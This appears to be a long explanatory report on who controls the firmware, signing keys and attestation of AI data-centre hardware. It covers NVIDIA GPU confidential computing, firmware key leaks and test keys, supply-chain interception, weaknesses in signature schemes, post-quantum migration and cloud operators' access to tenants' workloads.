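Changing a knob requires no new firmware, so an operator can do it without NVIDIA's help. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) switched confidential computing mode on and off through the GPU's control registers. The operator of a rented server can therefore decide whether its GPUs offer this protection, and a tenant needs an attestation report to check whether it is on.

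### Which control registers stay reachable

Registers are small storage cells that hold a chip's settings and status. The host reaches the GPU's registers through a 16-megabyte range of addresses. Normally, a host administrator can read and change them freely, and can read the GPU's memory by a similar route, without having to defeat any firmware. Anyone who takes over the host gets the same access. In confidential-computing mode, a filter in the GPU is supposed to block most of this access.

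NVIDIA doesn't publish a full list of the registers, so Gu and colleagues tested the filter by reading the whole address range in steps of four bytes, about 4.2 million reads, once in each mode.

| Response from the H100 | Normal mode | Confidential-computing mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | About 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of addresses that returned a nonzero value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. The filter works for most registers. It also makes the rest harder to investigate, because a zero could mean that the filter is hiding a register or that no register exists there.

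Gu and colleagues do not know what most of the 1,042 remaining fields do. NVIDIA says some registers must stay open for managing the GPU, and these fields may all be harmless. The researchers asked NVIDIA what each one is for and why it has to be reachable. Their scan only read the registers, so it doesn't show which of them a hostile host could change. They tested only one GPU model with one version of its start-up firmware, and an update could change the result.

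### What the owner and the vendor can do

The owner of an H100 decides whether and when to install a new driver or update the board's flash memory. But the owner cannot read the source code of the GPU's internal firmware, and cannot replace that firmware with their own version because the chip accepts only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Researchers face the same barrier. Graviton, an early proposal for confidential computing on GPUs, tested its changes to the GPU's command processor in emulation in 2018 because the researchers could not modify NVIDIA's.

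This barrier also protects the owner, because an intruder who controls the host and even the BMC cannot make the GSP run new firmware without NVIDIA's signing key or a flaw in the checks.

NVIDIA itself faces no such barrier, so in principle it could sign GSP firmware that copied model weights, altered computations or refused to start. Somebody would still have to install the driver package containing that firmware. Stolen weights would also have to leave the GPU, most likely through the host, because the GSP communicates only with the driver. The host's operator would have some chance of noticing hundreds of gigabytes of unexpected traffic. Making the firmware refuse to start would be much simpler, because no data would have to leave the machine.

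Gu and colleagues report no sign that NVIDIA has done any of this, and NVIDIA denies that its chips contain a kill switch. The study is weak evidence either way, because it tested whether data stays protected as it moves between the host and the GPU and did not search for hidden functions. To rule out such functions, an owner would need the source code and a way to confirm that the chip's firmware was built from it.

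### Flaws in GPU firmware and memory

Ordinary mistakes in signed firmware are better documented than deliberate misuse. In September 2025, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, described a wrong setting in the start-up firmware of NVIDIA's HGX and DGX systems that could let an attacker select an unsafe level of debug access. Chip designers use debug access to look inside a chip during development, so it can bypass the protections of normal use. The only listed effect was denial of service, and the severity score was 4.2 out of 10. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* adds that the flaw affected both Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor Blackwell. An attacker needed local access, and there was no known exploitation.

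In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* (2026) reported a similar flaw, a debug-mode weakness in a microcontroller of the B300, a later Blackwell product. It rated the flaw low in severity, and a patch was available.

NVIDIA has had more serious firmware flaws in the DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI work. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned of a critical flaw that let a privileged user reach protected areas of the Spark's main chip. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another flaw, from August 2026, in which the system firmware could write outside its proper memory area. It has a severity score of 8.2. Neither entry concerns a data-centre GPU, but they show that NVIDIA's signed firmware can contain the same kind of memory error as AMI's BMC firmware.

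NVIDIA has written some firmware components in the programming language SPARK to avoid these errors, according to Bristol, writing for AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools. The tools can prove mathematically that certain kinds of error are absent. The proofs cover only those components and those kinds of error.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU attack that does not rely on a firmware flaw. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which very rapid access to one row of cells flips bits in the next. The researchers ran a program with no special rights on the GPU and used the flipped bits to corrupt the tables that keep programs' memory apart. The program could then read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys and language-model weights. They also cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80 per cent to zero by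 changing a single instruction in one of NVIDIA's code libraries.

Lin and colleagues then got from the GPU to the host. The driver runs with full rights on the host and trusts some data that the GPU can write. By corrupting this data, they gained complete control of the host's operating system. The host's usual defence, hardware that limits which parts of its memory a device can reach, was on but did not stop them.

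Signature checks offered no protection, because the researchers altered memory after the GPU had started. The second step suggests that if the driver trusts data from the GPU, someone who controlled the GPU's firmware might be able to take over the host in the same way. Lin and colleagues did not test this.

Their attack has important limits. They used an RTX A6000, an Ampere card for workstations and some cloud servers, with error correction turned off. That setting was realistic, since two cloud companies rented out such cards with error correction off by default. Turning it on can slow the card by up to 10 per cent. The H100 and similar chips use a different type of memory, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when the researchers wrote. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing security notice on Rowhammer.

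### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Sources disagree about how Blackwell GPUs start. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, and they suspect that NVIDIA is moving the early security checks into SEC2. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the FSP starts the GSP on both Hopper and Blackwell, without SEC2. Both accounts could be right if the code Gu and colleagues found applies only to some Blackwell chips. The documentation is the better guide to the driver it describes because an NVIDIA engineer wrote it, but it includes a warning that details may change.

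The GSP remains central on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a piece of work to a B200, a data-centre chip of that generation, took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential-computing mode. They attribute the difference to the encrypted command channel between the host and the GSP. Traffic between GPUs is now encrypted as well. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the system was secure, so their results are not a check of Blackwell's firmware.

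For the Vera Rubin generation, NVIDIA says that confidential computing covers an entire rack. A tenant who uses the whole rack will depend on closed firmware in 72 GPUs, the host processors and the switches that connect them. This protects more of the tenant's data from the operator but makes the tenant rely on NVIDIA for more of the machine.

### Other makers' accelerators

Gu and colleagues examined only NVIDIA's H100, so their findings do not apply to other makers' chips. AMD's Instinct accelerators are the most similar to NVIDIA's, because AMD also sells them to server builders and cloud companies, and they also contain a security processor that checks and loads firmware for the chip's other parts. AMD therefore holds the signing key, while another company usually runs the machine.

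Google designs its TPUs and runs most of them in its own data centres, so one company signs the firmware, controls the management network and has physical access to the machines. No outside chip designer can change the firmware or refuse to update it, which makes Google more independent than a neocloud that rents out NVIDIA hardware. However, tenants have to trust Google both to run the data centre and to vouch for the chip, whereas NVIDIA can vouch for a GPU in another company's data centre to a tenant who distrusts the operator.

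Amazon's Trainium has a similar arrangement, since Amazon designs the chip and rents it out through its own cloud. Huawei does the same with its Ascend chips, but also sells servers that contain them. A company that buys Ascend servers for its own data centre depends on Huawei as a vendor, much as it would on NVIDIA, while a customer of Huawei's cloud depends on it as both vendor and operator.

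## Signing keys, updates and tampering before delivery

Many parts of an AI server accept only firmware signed with their maker's key, so whoever can use the key can change that firmware. An outsider can change it by stealing the key, tampering with the machine before delivery, or finding a weakness in the mathematics behind signatures. Thieves have stolen signing keys several times, and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has intercepted equipment in transit. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

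### How an update reaches a device

Server builders often base a BMC's firmware on another company's code, such as AMI's MegaRAC. The builder's engineers adapt the code to a particular board and compile it into an image, a single file for the board's flash chip. The builder then calculates a fingerprint of the image, a short number that would almost certainly be different if even one bit of the image changed, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Careful companies keep this key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but never releases the key.

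When the operator sends the signed image to the server, the BMC recalculates the image's fingerprint and writes the image to flash only if the fingerprint matches the signature. Secure boot repeats the check at every start, which catches changes made by other routes, such as attaching a programming tool directly to the flash chip.

Neither check would stop an intruder from installing old firmware. A release from 2022 with a known flaw still has a valid signature in 2026, so an intruder could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Engineers call this a rollback attack. To prevent it, the vendor puts a security version number inside the signed image, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. Many chips store this minimum in fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never restore, so the minimum can only rise.

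If the minimum version is 3 and the operator installs a patch numbered 4, the device burns another fuse, which raises the minimum to 4. It then rejects version 3, even though that version's signature is still valid. If only the update program compares version numbers, an intruder can bypass the check by writing an old version directly to the flash chip. Start-up code that checks the fuses will reject the old version however it got there.

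Rollback protection prevents the operator from returning to an earlier version if the new one turns out to be faulty. It also gives the vendor more power, because one accepted update can make every earlier version unusable on that machine. Without it, flawed releases remain a danger as long as the device trusts the key that signed them. Supermicro, for example, had not replaced its signing keys after repairing its BMC update check, so its flawed older images still had valid signatures.

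### Why a stolen root key stays useful

Intel's Boot Guard, which protects the first part of the BIOS, uses a chain of keys. A small program signed by Intel runs before the BIOS and checks two short signed lists that the computer's maker supplies (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025, *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*).

| Link in the chain | What it approves | Can the maker replace it after sale? |
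|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the maker's root key, burned into fuses | The key manifest | No |
| Key manifest, signed with the root key | The key that signs the boot policy | Yes, by signing a new manifest with the root key |
| Boot policy manifest, signed with that second key | The first block of the BIOS | Yes, by signing a new policy |
| First block of the BIOS | The code that starts next | Yes, with a new policy that matches it |

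If someone steals the second key, the maker can recover by creating another key, naming it in a new key manifest, and using a higher version number to block the old manifest.

A thief with the root key is a much bigger problem. The maker can create a new root key in seconds, but the fuses in every computer it has sold still contain the old fingerprint. Any new manifest for those computers has to be signed with the stolen key, so they can't tell the maker's manifests from the thief's.

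Makers accept this risk because if software could replace the fingerprint, an intruder could too. Some chips reduce the risk by storing several root keys, each with a fuse that can retire it. This helps only if the maker installed the spare keys before sale and stored their private halves separately from the stolen one.

Expiry dates on certificates usually do little to restrict firmware. A device that has just powered on may have no trustworthy clock, and its start-up code often ignores dates. Matrosov and Pagani examined certificates for an Intel module that checks part of the BIOS, and 68 per cent of those they found in the wild had expired, though they did not count this as a vulnerability.

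Secure Boot uses a list of programs and keys that a computer must refuse, but companies have to distribute it. In July 2024 Microsoft published an update that blocked programs vulnerable to a known Secure Boot bypass. The UEFI Forum, the industry body responsible for the standard, did not include the update in its own list. Matrosov and Pagani report that machines that did not get their list from Microsoft lacked the protection for about six months. This kind of gap matters for AI servers because they mostly run Linux.

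### Keys that escaped

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from NVIDIA and published two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. NVIDIA had used them to sign Windows software, including drivers. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still loaded drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions for some old certificates. Within days, security researchers found malware with NVIDIA's signature. Microsoft told administrators they could set rules for which NVIDIA drivers Windows would load.

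The evidence for the theft and misuse is strong, since anyone could inspect the signed malware. But the stolen certificates were for signing Windows programs, and no public evidence shows that Lapsus$ obtained the keys for GPU firmware. The misuse endangered Windows computers in general, including those without an NVIDIA chip, so a count of affected NVIDIA products would not be meaningful.

In 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message stole 1.5 terabytes of source code, databases and private keys, including firmware keys, from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reports that Binarly found keys for signing the firmware images of 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* also gives 116, while TechRadar's *The MSI data breach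 might have leaked some very important Intel code* quotes 166. Binarly's later slides for RSAC (2025), a security conference, give "more than 100".

The affected chips were PC processors, so the leak did not directly expose AI servers. Binarly said the keys also affected products from Intel, Lenovo, Supermicro and others, but Supermicro told PC Gamer that it had checked its products and found none affected (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

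A thief with a Boot Guard key still needs a way to write to the victim's flash chip. Boot Guard is meant to stop an attacker who has that access by refusing the altered BIOS at the next start, but it would accept the altered BIOS on a machine whose root key has leaked. MSI cannot change the fuses in computers it has already sold, so those computers will remain exposed until their owners retire them.

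Intel later published a paper on how manufacturers should handle their keys. Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images* objects that good instructions give little assurance unless someone checks the finished products. It adds that most tools for generating these keys read the private key from an ordinary file, which is easy to copy. Binarly's complaint gained support in March 2025, when a researcher told Binarly about a firmware update package from Clevo, a Taiwanese laptop maker, that contained Clevo's private Boot Guard keys.

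### Test keys in finished products

PKfail, a Secure Boot vulnerability that Binarly disclosed in July 2024, resulted from carelessness. Whoever holds Secure Boot's master key, called the Platform Key, can change the lists of what a computer trusts. AMI gave its customers sample Platform Keys for testing, with names such as "DO NOT TRUST", but many manufacturers never replaced them. Binarly's *PKfail* explains that different manufacturers therefore shared a master key that none of them had created.

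One of these private keys became public in January 2023, when somebody posted a collection of firmware code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The collection, which stayed online until June, contained AMI's code, code from the Taiwanese manufacturer AAEON, and the private key. Matrosov and Pagani found the matching public key in 364 products from Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Its certificate had expired in November 2021, but they were still finding it in firmware as late as June 2024.

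Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reported an initial count of 813 products with untrusted keys, and Candid.Technology's *Pkfail flaw affects 972 devices, 791 firmware* later reported 972. Most of these products had a test key whose private half had not appeared in public, so they were at less immediate risk than the 364 products whose private key had.

Binarly also offered a free service that checked firmware for such keys. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, reports untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or 7.8 per cent. The affected images came from enterprise servers, medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. About nine in ten of the images in his breakdown had a key from AMI. Another 61 had a key that Insyde, a Taiwanese firmware supplier, generated in 2011, and some devices with that key were still on sale. By October 2025 the service had found untrusted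 keys in 1,380 of 13,125 images. The uploads may overstate the rate, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to submit their firmware, but Binarly's own collection of 80,000 images gave a similar result of 10 per cent.

Owners can repair PKfail because the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recommends installing the manufacturer's latest firmware. It also points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key. Manufacturers seem to have learned from the episode, since Matrosov and Pagani found almost no affected firmware released in 2025. Nobody has counted how many older machines still have a test key, or how many of them are AI servers.

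A similar problem in BMC firmware could be harder to fix. Binarly's *Repeatable Failures* (2024) traces the start-up checks of a Supermicro board with an ASPEED AST2600 management chip. Code in the chip's permanent memory checks a small loader, which checks a larger loader, which checks the BMC's operating system. At each step the researchers could examine, the firmware accepted a signature from any one of several keys. One key belonged to a certificate called "RD1 BMC Test Key - DO NOT TRUST", valid until 2070.

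Binarly listed 28 affected Supermicro products. In some other firmware images, the first loader was signed with the test key, so Binarly suspects that some chips have this key in their permanent memory, from which Supermicro could not remove it.

Supermicro rejected the finding. It said that its products first check the whole image with a production key and that it strictly controls access to the test key, so the test key cannot bypass anything. Binarly could not confirm the first check without reading the chip's permanent memory, and noted that ASPEED's default code checks only the first loader. Both sides agree that the private test key has not leaked. The case is evidence of poor practice and a possible future problem, but nobody has demonstrated an attack.

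### The companies behind a server's firmware

Several companies contribute to one machine's firmware, so a leak at one can expose another's products, even if the second company's own security is excellent. In 2022 somebody published six gigabytes of firmware source code and tools from LCFC, a Lenovo manufacturing company in China. The files included code from Intel, Insyde and Lenovo, and several private keys.

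| Stage | Examples | Headquarters | Influence over firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC chip design | ASPEED, Nuvoton | Taiwan | Writes the chip's permanent start-up code |
| Accelerator manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan | Makes NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, including their permanent code |
| BMC and BIOS code | AMI, Phoenix | United States | Supplies source code and sample keys to builders |
| BIOS and BMC code | Insyde | Taiwan | The same |
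| Server design | NVIDIA, Dell, HPE, Supermicro | United States | Adapts the code and signs the final image |
| Server design | Lenovo | Hong Kong, with major offices in Beijing and the United States | The same |
| Contract manufacturing | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, with factories in several countries | Loads the first firmware and often burns the fuses |

ASPEED is by far the largest supplier of BMC chips. Rough industry estimates often put its share at around 70 per cent. Reliable market-share figures for BMC and BIOS firmware are harder to find, partly because large builders such as Dell and HPE write much of their own BMC software. The number of brands that shared AMI's test keys indicates how widely AMI's code is used, but not its share of sales.

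Taiwan appears in almost every part of the table, and US companies hold most of the keys that sign the finished firmware. Factories also matter because the builder's control over a board begins when someone burns the fingerprint of the builder's key into the fuses. A contract manufacturer's staff may do this on the production line. If they skip that step, the board will usually run firmware from anyone, and the buyer may not notice.

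### Interception by the NSA

An attacker can tamper with equipment after it leaves the factory without the supplier's cooperation. In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the NSA diverted some computer deliveries to secret workshops, where staff installed surveillance software or hardware before sending the packages on. The magazine also published pages from an internal NSA catalogue of such tools, most of them dating from about 2008.

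Several of these tools targeted servers. DEITYBOUNCE altered the BIOS of certain Dell PowerEdge models so that it could install other spying software each time the operating system started. IRONCHEF worked similarly on an HP ProLiant server and was used with a hidden radio device. GODSURGE used a debugging connection on the motherboard of Dell servers. All of them could survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

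In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents from the NSA contractor Edward Snowden in his book *No Place to Hide*. In one, an internal newsletter from June 2010, an NSA manager described intercepting shipments of servers and routers, installing implants and repackaging the equipment. Photographs showed staff opening a box from Cisco, a US maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later shipped some sensitive orders to decoy addresses.

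The evidence that the NSA intercepted shipments is strong, because it comes from the agency's own staff writing for colleagues. The catalogue is good evidence that the tools existed, but it does not show how often the NSA used each one or against whom. There is no public evidence that the makers knew.

The server models in the catalogue are long obsolete, and a modern root of trust should detect a simple change to the BIOS. Added hardware is harder to detect, because signatures cover only firmware, not extra components on the board. Any state through which a shipment passes could attempt the same kind of tampering, so a server's delivery route adds to the jurisdictions that affect it.

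### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had placed tiny spy chips on Supermicro motherboards at subcontractors' factories in China. The article said the chips communicated with the BMC and gave the attackers a way into the server, and that almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, had received altered boards. Bloomberg said that 17 people had confirmed parts of the story, nearly all of them anonymously.

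Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in detail, and China's government also rejected it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's accounts. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had examined a sample of its boards, including types sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware.

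Bloomberg stood by its reporting. In February 2021 it said in a second article that US officials had secretly investigated Supermicro products for years and had found altered BIOS code as well as added chips. Supermicro denied this too.

The attack is technically possible. At a hacker conference in December 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that sat between a Supermicro board's BMC and its flash chip and changed the firmware as the BMC read it. A BMC that checks firmware signatures using code in its permanent memory, as ASPEED's AST2600 can, would make this much harder. Older ASPEED chips had no such check.

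But Hudson showed only that someone could build the device. Bloomberg described attacks on many companies over several years, yet nobody has publicly produced an altered board, an X-ray of one or a copy of the malicious code. Some of the evidence could be secret, and company denials alone prove little. Still, Bloomberg's central claim remains unproven after eight years, and the public evidence for it is far weaker than the evidence against the NSA.

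### If the mathematics fails

Key theft and interception usually affect particular companies' products, but a weakness in a signature scheme could affect every device that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased AI models, according to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December 2026. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

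The statement does not say whether any of the weak algorithms protects firmware. The NSA warned about firmware signatures in its announcement of 2 December, but the reason it gave was that they are difficult to update.

A signature scheme is secure only if nobody can work out a valid signature from public information in a practical amount of time. A weakness in the scheme reduces the work required. The reduction may be too small to matter in practice, or it may let someone with enough computing power forge signatures without stealing a key. In the worst case, anyone who knew the method could sign firmware that the chip would accept as the vendor's, including an owner who wanted to remove restrictions the vendor had built into the chip.

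A signature check can fail even if nobody steals a key. In 2025 Google researchers showed that they could make AMD processors accept forged updates to their microcode, the lowest-level instructions that control how a processor works. AMD's check depended on a key that should have been secret, but AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication. Matrosov and Pagani report that AMD used this key from the first Zen generation until at least Zen 4, a range that includes the host processors in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested.

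The researchers demonstrated the flaw by making the processor's random number generator always return 4. An attacker would need administrator rights on the host to exploit it. AMD could fix the check with an update because the faulty code could be changed.

A broken signature scheme in permanent code would be worse, because an attacker could also forge signatures for any new key of the same type. The vendor could change the algorithm in later stages of the start-up sequence, but an attacker able to write to the flash chip could forge the first stage and have it skip the rest. The vendor would also need to send its fixes before forgery became practical, because afterwards the device could not tell a real update from a forged one.

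Attestation also depends on signatures. If an attacker worked out the private key behind a GPU's certificate, an operator could send a tenant a report that passes verification even though the GPU's protection was off. NVIDIA could not replace the identity keys burned into H100s it has already sold.

### Post-quantum signatures in firmware

Firmware has been slow to adopt the new algorithms. In 2021, Intel engineers discussed how the algorithms would affect the BIOS. Four years later, Matrosov and Pagani found that people were still discussing the change and had built a few proofs of concept, and they expected the full change to take years. A single server has many kinds of firmware, and each needs new signing tools, new update packages and often new hardware.

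NIST published its main post-quantum signature standard, ML-DSA, in August 2024. NVIDIA had already announced the H100 and the first Blackwell chips, so their permanent code is unlikely to support the final standard. The H100's attestation certificates use an older type of signature. Caliptra, a newer open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped to develop, supports post-quantum signatures for its own firmware.

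US government purchasing rules may speed this up. NSA (2026) says that new commercial products for US national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms starting in 2027, and that by 2030 agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot. Otto (2026) reports that an executive order moved the deadline for the wider federal government from 2035 to 2030. These rules do not bind commercial AI data centres, but vendors often sell the same chips to them and to the government.

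*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reproduces the NSA's December advice, which gives priority to firmware signatures and roots of trust because they "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". The advice tells organisations to plan to replace hardware where necessary. Cloud companies often use servers for five or six years, so a machine bought in early 2027 with an old root of trust could still be running in 2032.

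Choosing a replacement is also risky, because researchers have had less time to test the new algorithms. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Otto reports that later research by Anthropic also weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA, but gave no practical way to break the scheme. The joint statement says the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to this research.

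Hash-based signatures such as LMS, which the NSA also approves for firmware, are a more conservative option than ML-DSA because they rely only on the kind of fingerprint function that firmware checks already use, rather than on newer mathematics. Each key can make only a limited number of signatures, which is acceptable for a vendor that releases a few updates a year. But the vendor must record exactly which parts of the key it has used, because reusing a part could let others forge a signature.

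A device can also require two signatures of different types on every image. An attacker would then have to break both schemes, so a flaw discovered later in one would not immediately expose the device. This requires more code in permanent memory and makes images larger. An ML-DSA signature at the level the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, about nine times the size of an older 4,096-bit RSA signature. That size is trivial for a server's flash chip but can be a constraint in a security processor, which has little permanent or working memory.

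## What the cloud operator can reach, and how confidential computing limits it

A cloud operator can reach a tenant's work without a stolen signing key, because it owns the server, runs the management network and decides who enters the building. On an ordinary rented server, the tenant relies mostly on contracts, audits and the operator's wish to keep its customers for protection.

Most cloud customers rent a virtual machine. A program called the hypervisor runs beneath the virtual machines on a server and divides the processor, memory and devices among them. To do this it has to control the server's memory, so its administrator can copy or change a running virtual machine's memory, including any model weights the customer has loaded there, or pause the machine. The administrator can also read the memory of a GPU assigned to the customer, unless the GPU is in confidential-computing mode.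 The customer is unlikely to notice the copying, because it happens outside the virtual machine.

On a bare-metal server, the operator loses the easiest way to copy memory but keeps its other channels.

| Operator's channel | Against a virtual machine | Against a bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Read and alter memory; pause or delete the machine | Usually none |
| BMC account | Take over the host, and through it every virtual machine; cut the power | Take over the tenant's operating system, usually after a restart; cut the power |
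| Network and storage | Read or alter unencrypted traffic and files; disconnect the tenant | The same |
| Staff in the building | Remove drives, attach devices, unplug the server | The same |

Encrypting the drives protects a tenant against someone who steals one, but does little against a hypervisor administrator, who can copy the decryption key from memory.

Several companies may also share the operator's powers. Many neoclouds rent space in data centres run by other companies, and server makers send their own technicians to replace failed parts. A technician can remove a drive or attach a device without a password.

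### Access through support staff

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. US rules restricted who could work on those systems, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US staff with security clearances. An engineer in China described what needed to be done, and an escort entered the commands.

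Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience who were paid little more than the minimum wage. An escort could therefore authorise a command without being able to tell whether it was harmful. The systems held sensitive but unclassified data, including material that supported military operations.

Microsoft said the arrangement followed government requirements and that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data. Within days of the report, it stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud, and the defence secretary ordered a review. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had stolen data or sabotaged a system, so the case is evidence only of an opportunity to do so. It involved general cloud services rather than AI servers, but AI servers also need remote specialists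 when something breaks. A tenant would rarely know who these specialists are or where they work.

### Amazon's attempt to remove operator access

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has tried to design its servers so that its own staff cannot log in to them. Its Nitro system moves networking, storage and management from the host to separate cards with their own processors. A security chip on the motherboard prevents the host from changing the server's firmware. The hypervisor that remains on the host is small and has no command line or network connection of its own, so administrators cannot log in to it. Staff can use only a fixed set of commands, which AWS records. AWS says none of these commands gives access to a customer's memory. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

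Nitro restrains AWS's employees more than AWS itself, because AWS writes and signs the firmware on the cards and could change it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says that Nitro does not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. The essay still rates Nitro as the cleanest model among the three largest clouds, because AWS signs a single document about the machine and its software that customers can easily check, and customers know from the start that everything depends on AWS.

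### Encrypting the virtual machine and the GPU together

Confidential computing is meant to protect the tenant even if the operator is hostile. NVIDIA's version works only with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, which Intel provides through TDX and AMD through SEV-SNP.

The processor creates a temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. A circuit in the processor's memory controller uses the key to encrypt data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor still assigns memory and processor time, but if it copies the virtual machine's memory, it gets only encrypted data. AMD's processors also keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, which is supposed to stop the hypervisor from altering or swapping blocks.

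This protection ends at the edge of the processor. Data sent to a GPU crosses connections and memory that the operator controls, and the GPU has to work on unencrypted data. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore need their own encrypted channel.

NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, shares a secret with the GPU's system processor. Gu and colleagues found that this secret yields 44 keys on an H100. Six protect management traffic with the system processor, six protect traffic to the SEC2 security processor, and 32 belong to the engines that copy data in and out of GPU memory. Traffic in each direction has its own key.

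To send model weights to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts them and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the operator can all reach. The operator sees only encrypted data there. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected part of the GPU's memory. Results return the same way. A counter that changes with every message prevents the operator from resending an old message it has recorded. Once one of the GPU's computing units has used protected memory, the GPU blocks that unit from any other memory, so a program cannot accidentally write secrets where the host can read them.

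The tenant still has to get the weights into the virtual machine. A cautious tenant uploads them encrypted and keeps the decryption key on a server the operator does not control. That server releases the key only after the processor and the GPU have both proved what they are and what they are running.

### How the GPU proves what it is

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the H100's attestation from NVIDIA's open-source tools and from the reports and certificates they captured.

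1. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the identity key it has burned into the chip.
2. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in the chip with fingerprints of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for this second key.
3. The tenant's verification program, which can run inside the virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from the driver. The program replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one.
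4. The program checks each signature and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
5. The GPU produces a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with the attestation key. Each record includes a fingerprint of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
6. The program downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares the fingerprints.
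7. If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its ready state and begin work.

A successful check means a genuine NVIDIA GPU is running firmware NVIDIA has approved. The check covers only the GPU, so the tenant has to check the processor and its virtual machine separately. It also provides no information about the building the GPU is in.

### Whom the tenant still has to trust

Because confidential computing leaves availability unprotected, the operator can always switch the machine off, delete the virtual machine or refuse to start it.

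The tenant also has to trust the chip's maker, which often judges the evidence. In its monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, for example, NVIDIA sends each GPU's evidence to its own attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. A tenant can check the evidence independently, but only against values NVIDIA supplies, so harmful firmware that NVIDIA had approved would pass. NVIDIA could also revoke a GPU's certificates. The chip would still work, but customers who require attestation would reject it.

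Tenants depend on Intel and AMD in a similar way. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the maker of a processor knows its attestation key or the secret from which that key is derived. The maker, or someone who stole its records, could therefore forge the processor's attestation report.

The operator often supplies part of the protected software too. The Ritual engineer's essay compares what customers can verify at the three largest clouds.

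| Service | What the signed evidence shows | What the customer cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Google's confidential virtual machines | The processor is genuine and the start-up firmware is a file that Google released | What the firmware does, because Google does not publish its source code; whether the machine is in a Google data centre |
| Microsoft Azure's confidential virtual machines | The machine is in Azure and has started Microsoft's supervising software | Whether that software matches the source code Microsoft published |
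| AWS Nitro | AWS vouches for the machine and the measured software | AWS itself |

Google's start-up firmware runs inside the protected virtual machine, where a hidden function could read anything. The host also gives the virtual machine hardware configuration tables, which can contain small programs that the virtual machine's operating system runs. In 2025 researchers showed that a malicious host could use such tables to read and write a virtual machine's encrypted memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes no signed reference values for these tables, so it could add a backdoor through them. The essay gives no evidence that Google has done so.

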